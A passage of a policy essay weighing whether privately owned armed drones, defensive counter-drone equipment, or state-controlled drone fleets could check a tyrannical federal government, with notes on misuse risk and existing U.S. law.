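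Letting people own armed drones might restore the balance, but it would also arm some people who wanted to commit murder. The United States has about 260 million adults. If one in 100,000 misused such a weapon, there would be 2,600 attackers, who could strike from several kilometres away and might never be identified. Federal law forbids people to arm a drone without special permission, largely for this reason.

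Not all armed citizens would oppose the tyrant. Hitler's storm troopers were private citizens, and they helped to destroy the Weimar Republic. Citizens who did resist would have to coordinate thousands of separately owned machines against a government with jammers, interceptors and a single chain of command.

Defensive equipment would be less dangerous. Nets and small interceptors could protect a building or a crowd but would be of little use for holding a city. Jammers are more problematic because they also interrupt emergency calls and aircraft navigation, and American law bans their private use. Another possibility is to give the machines to the states, so that each of the fifty governors would command a part. The National Guard already works roughly like this, but the president can take command of it, as Trump did in California in 2025. Congress would have to limit that power before the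 states' machines could counterbalance the president's.
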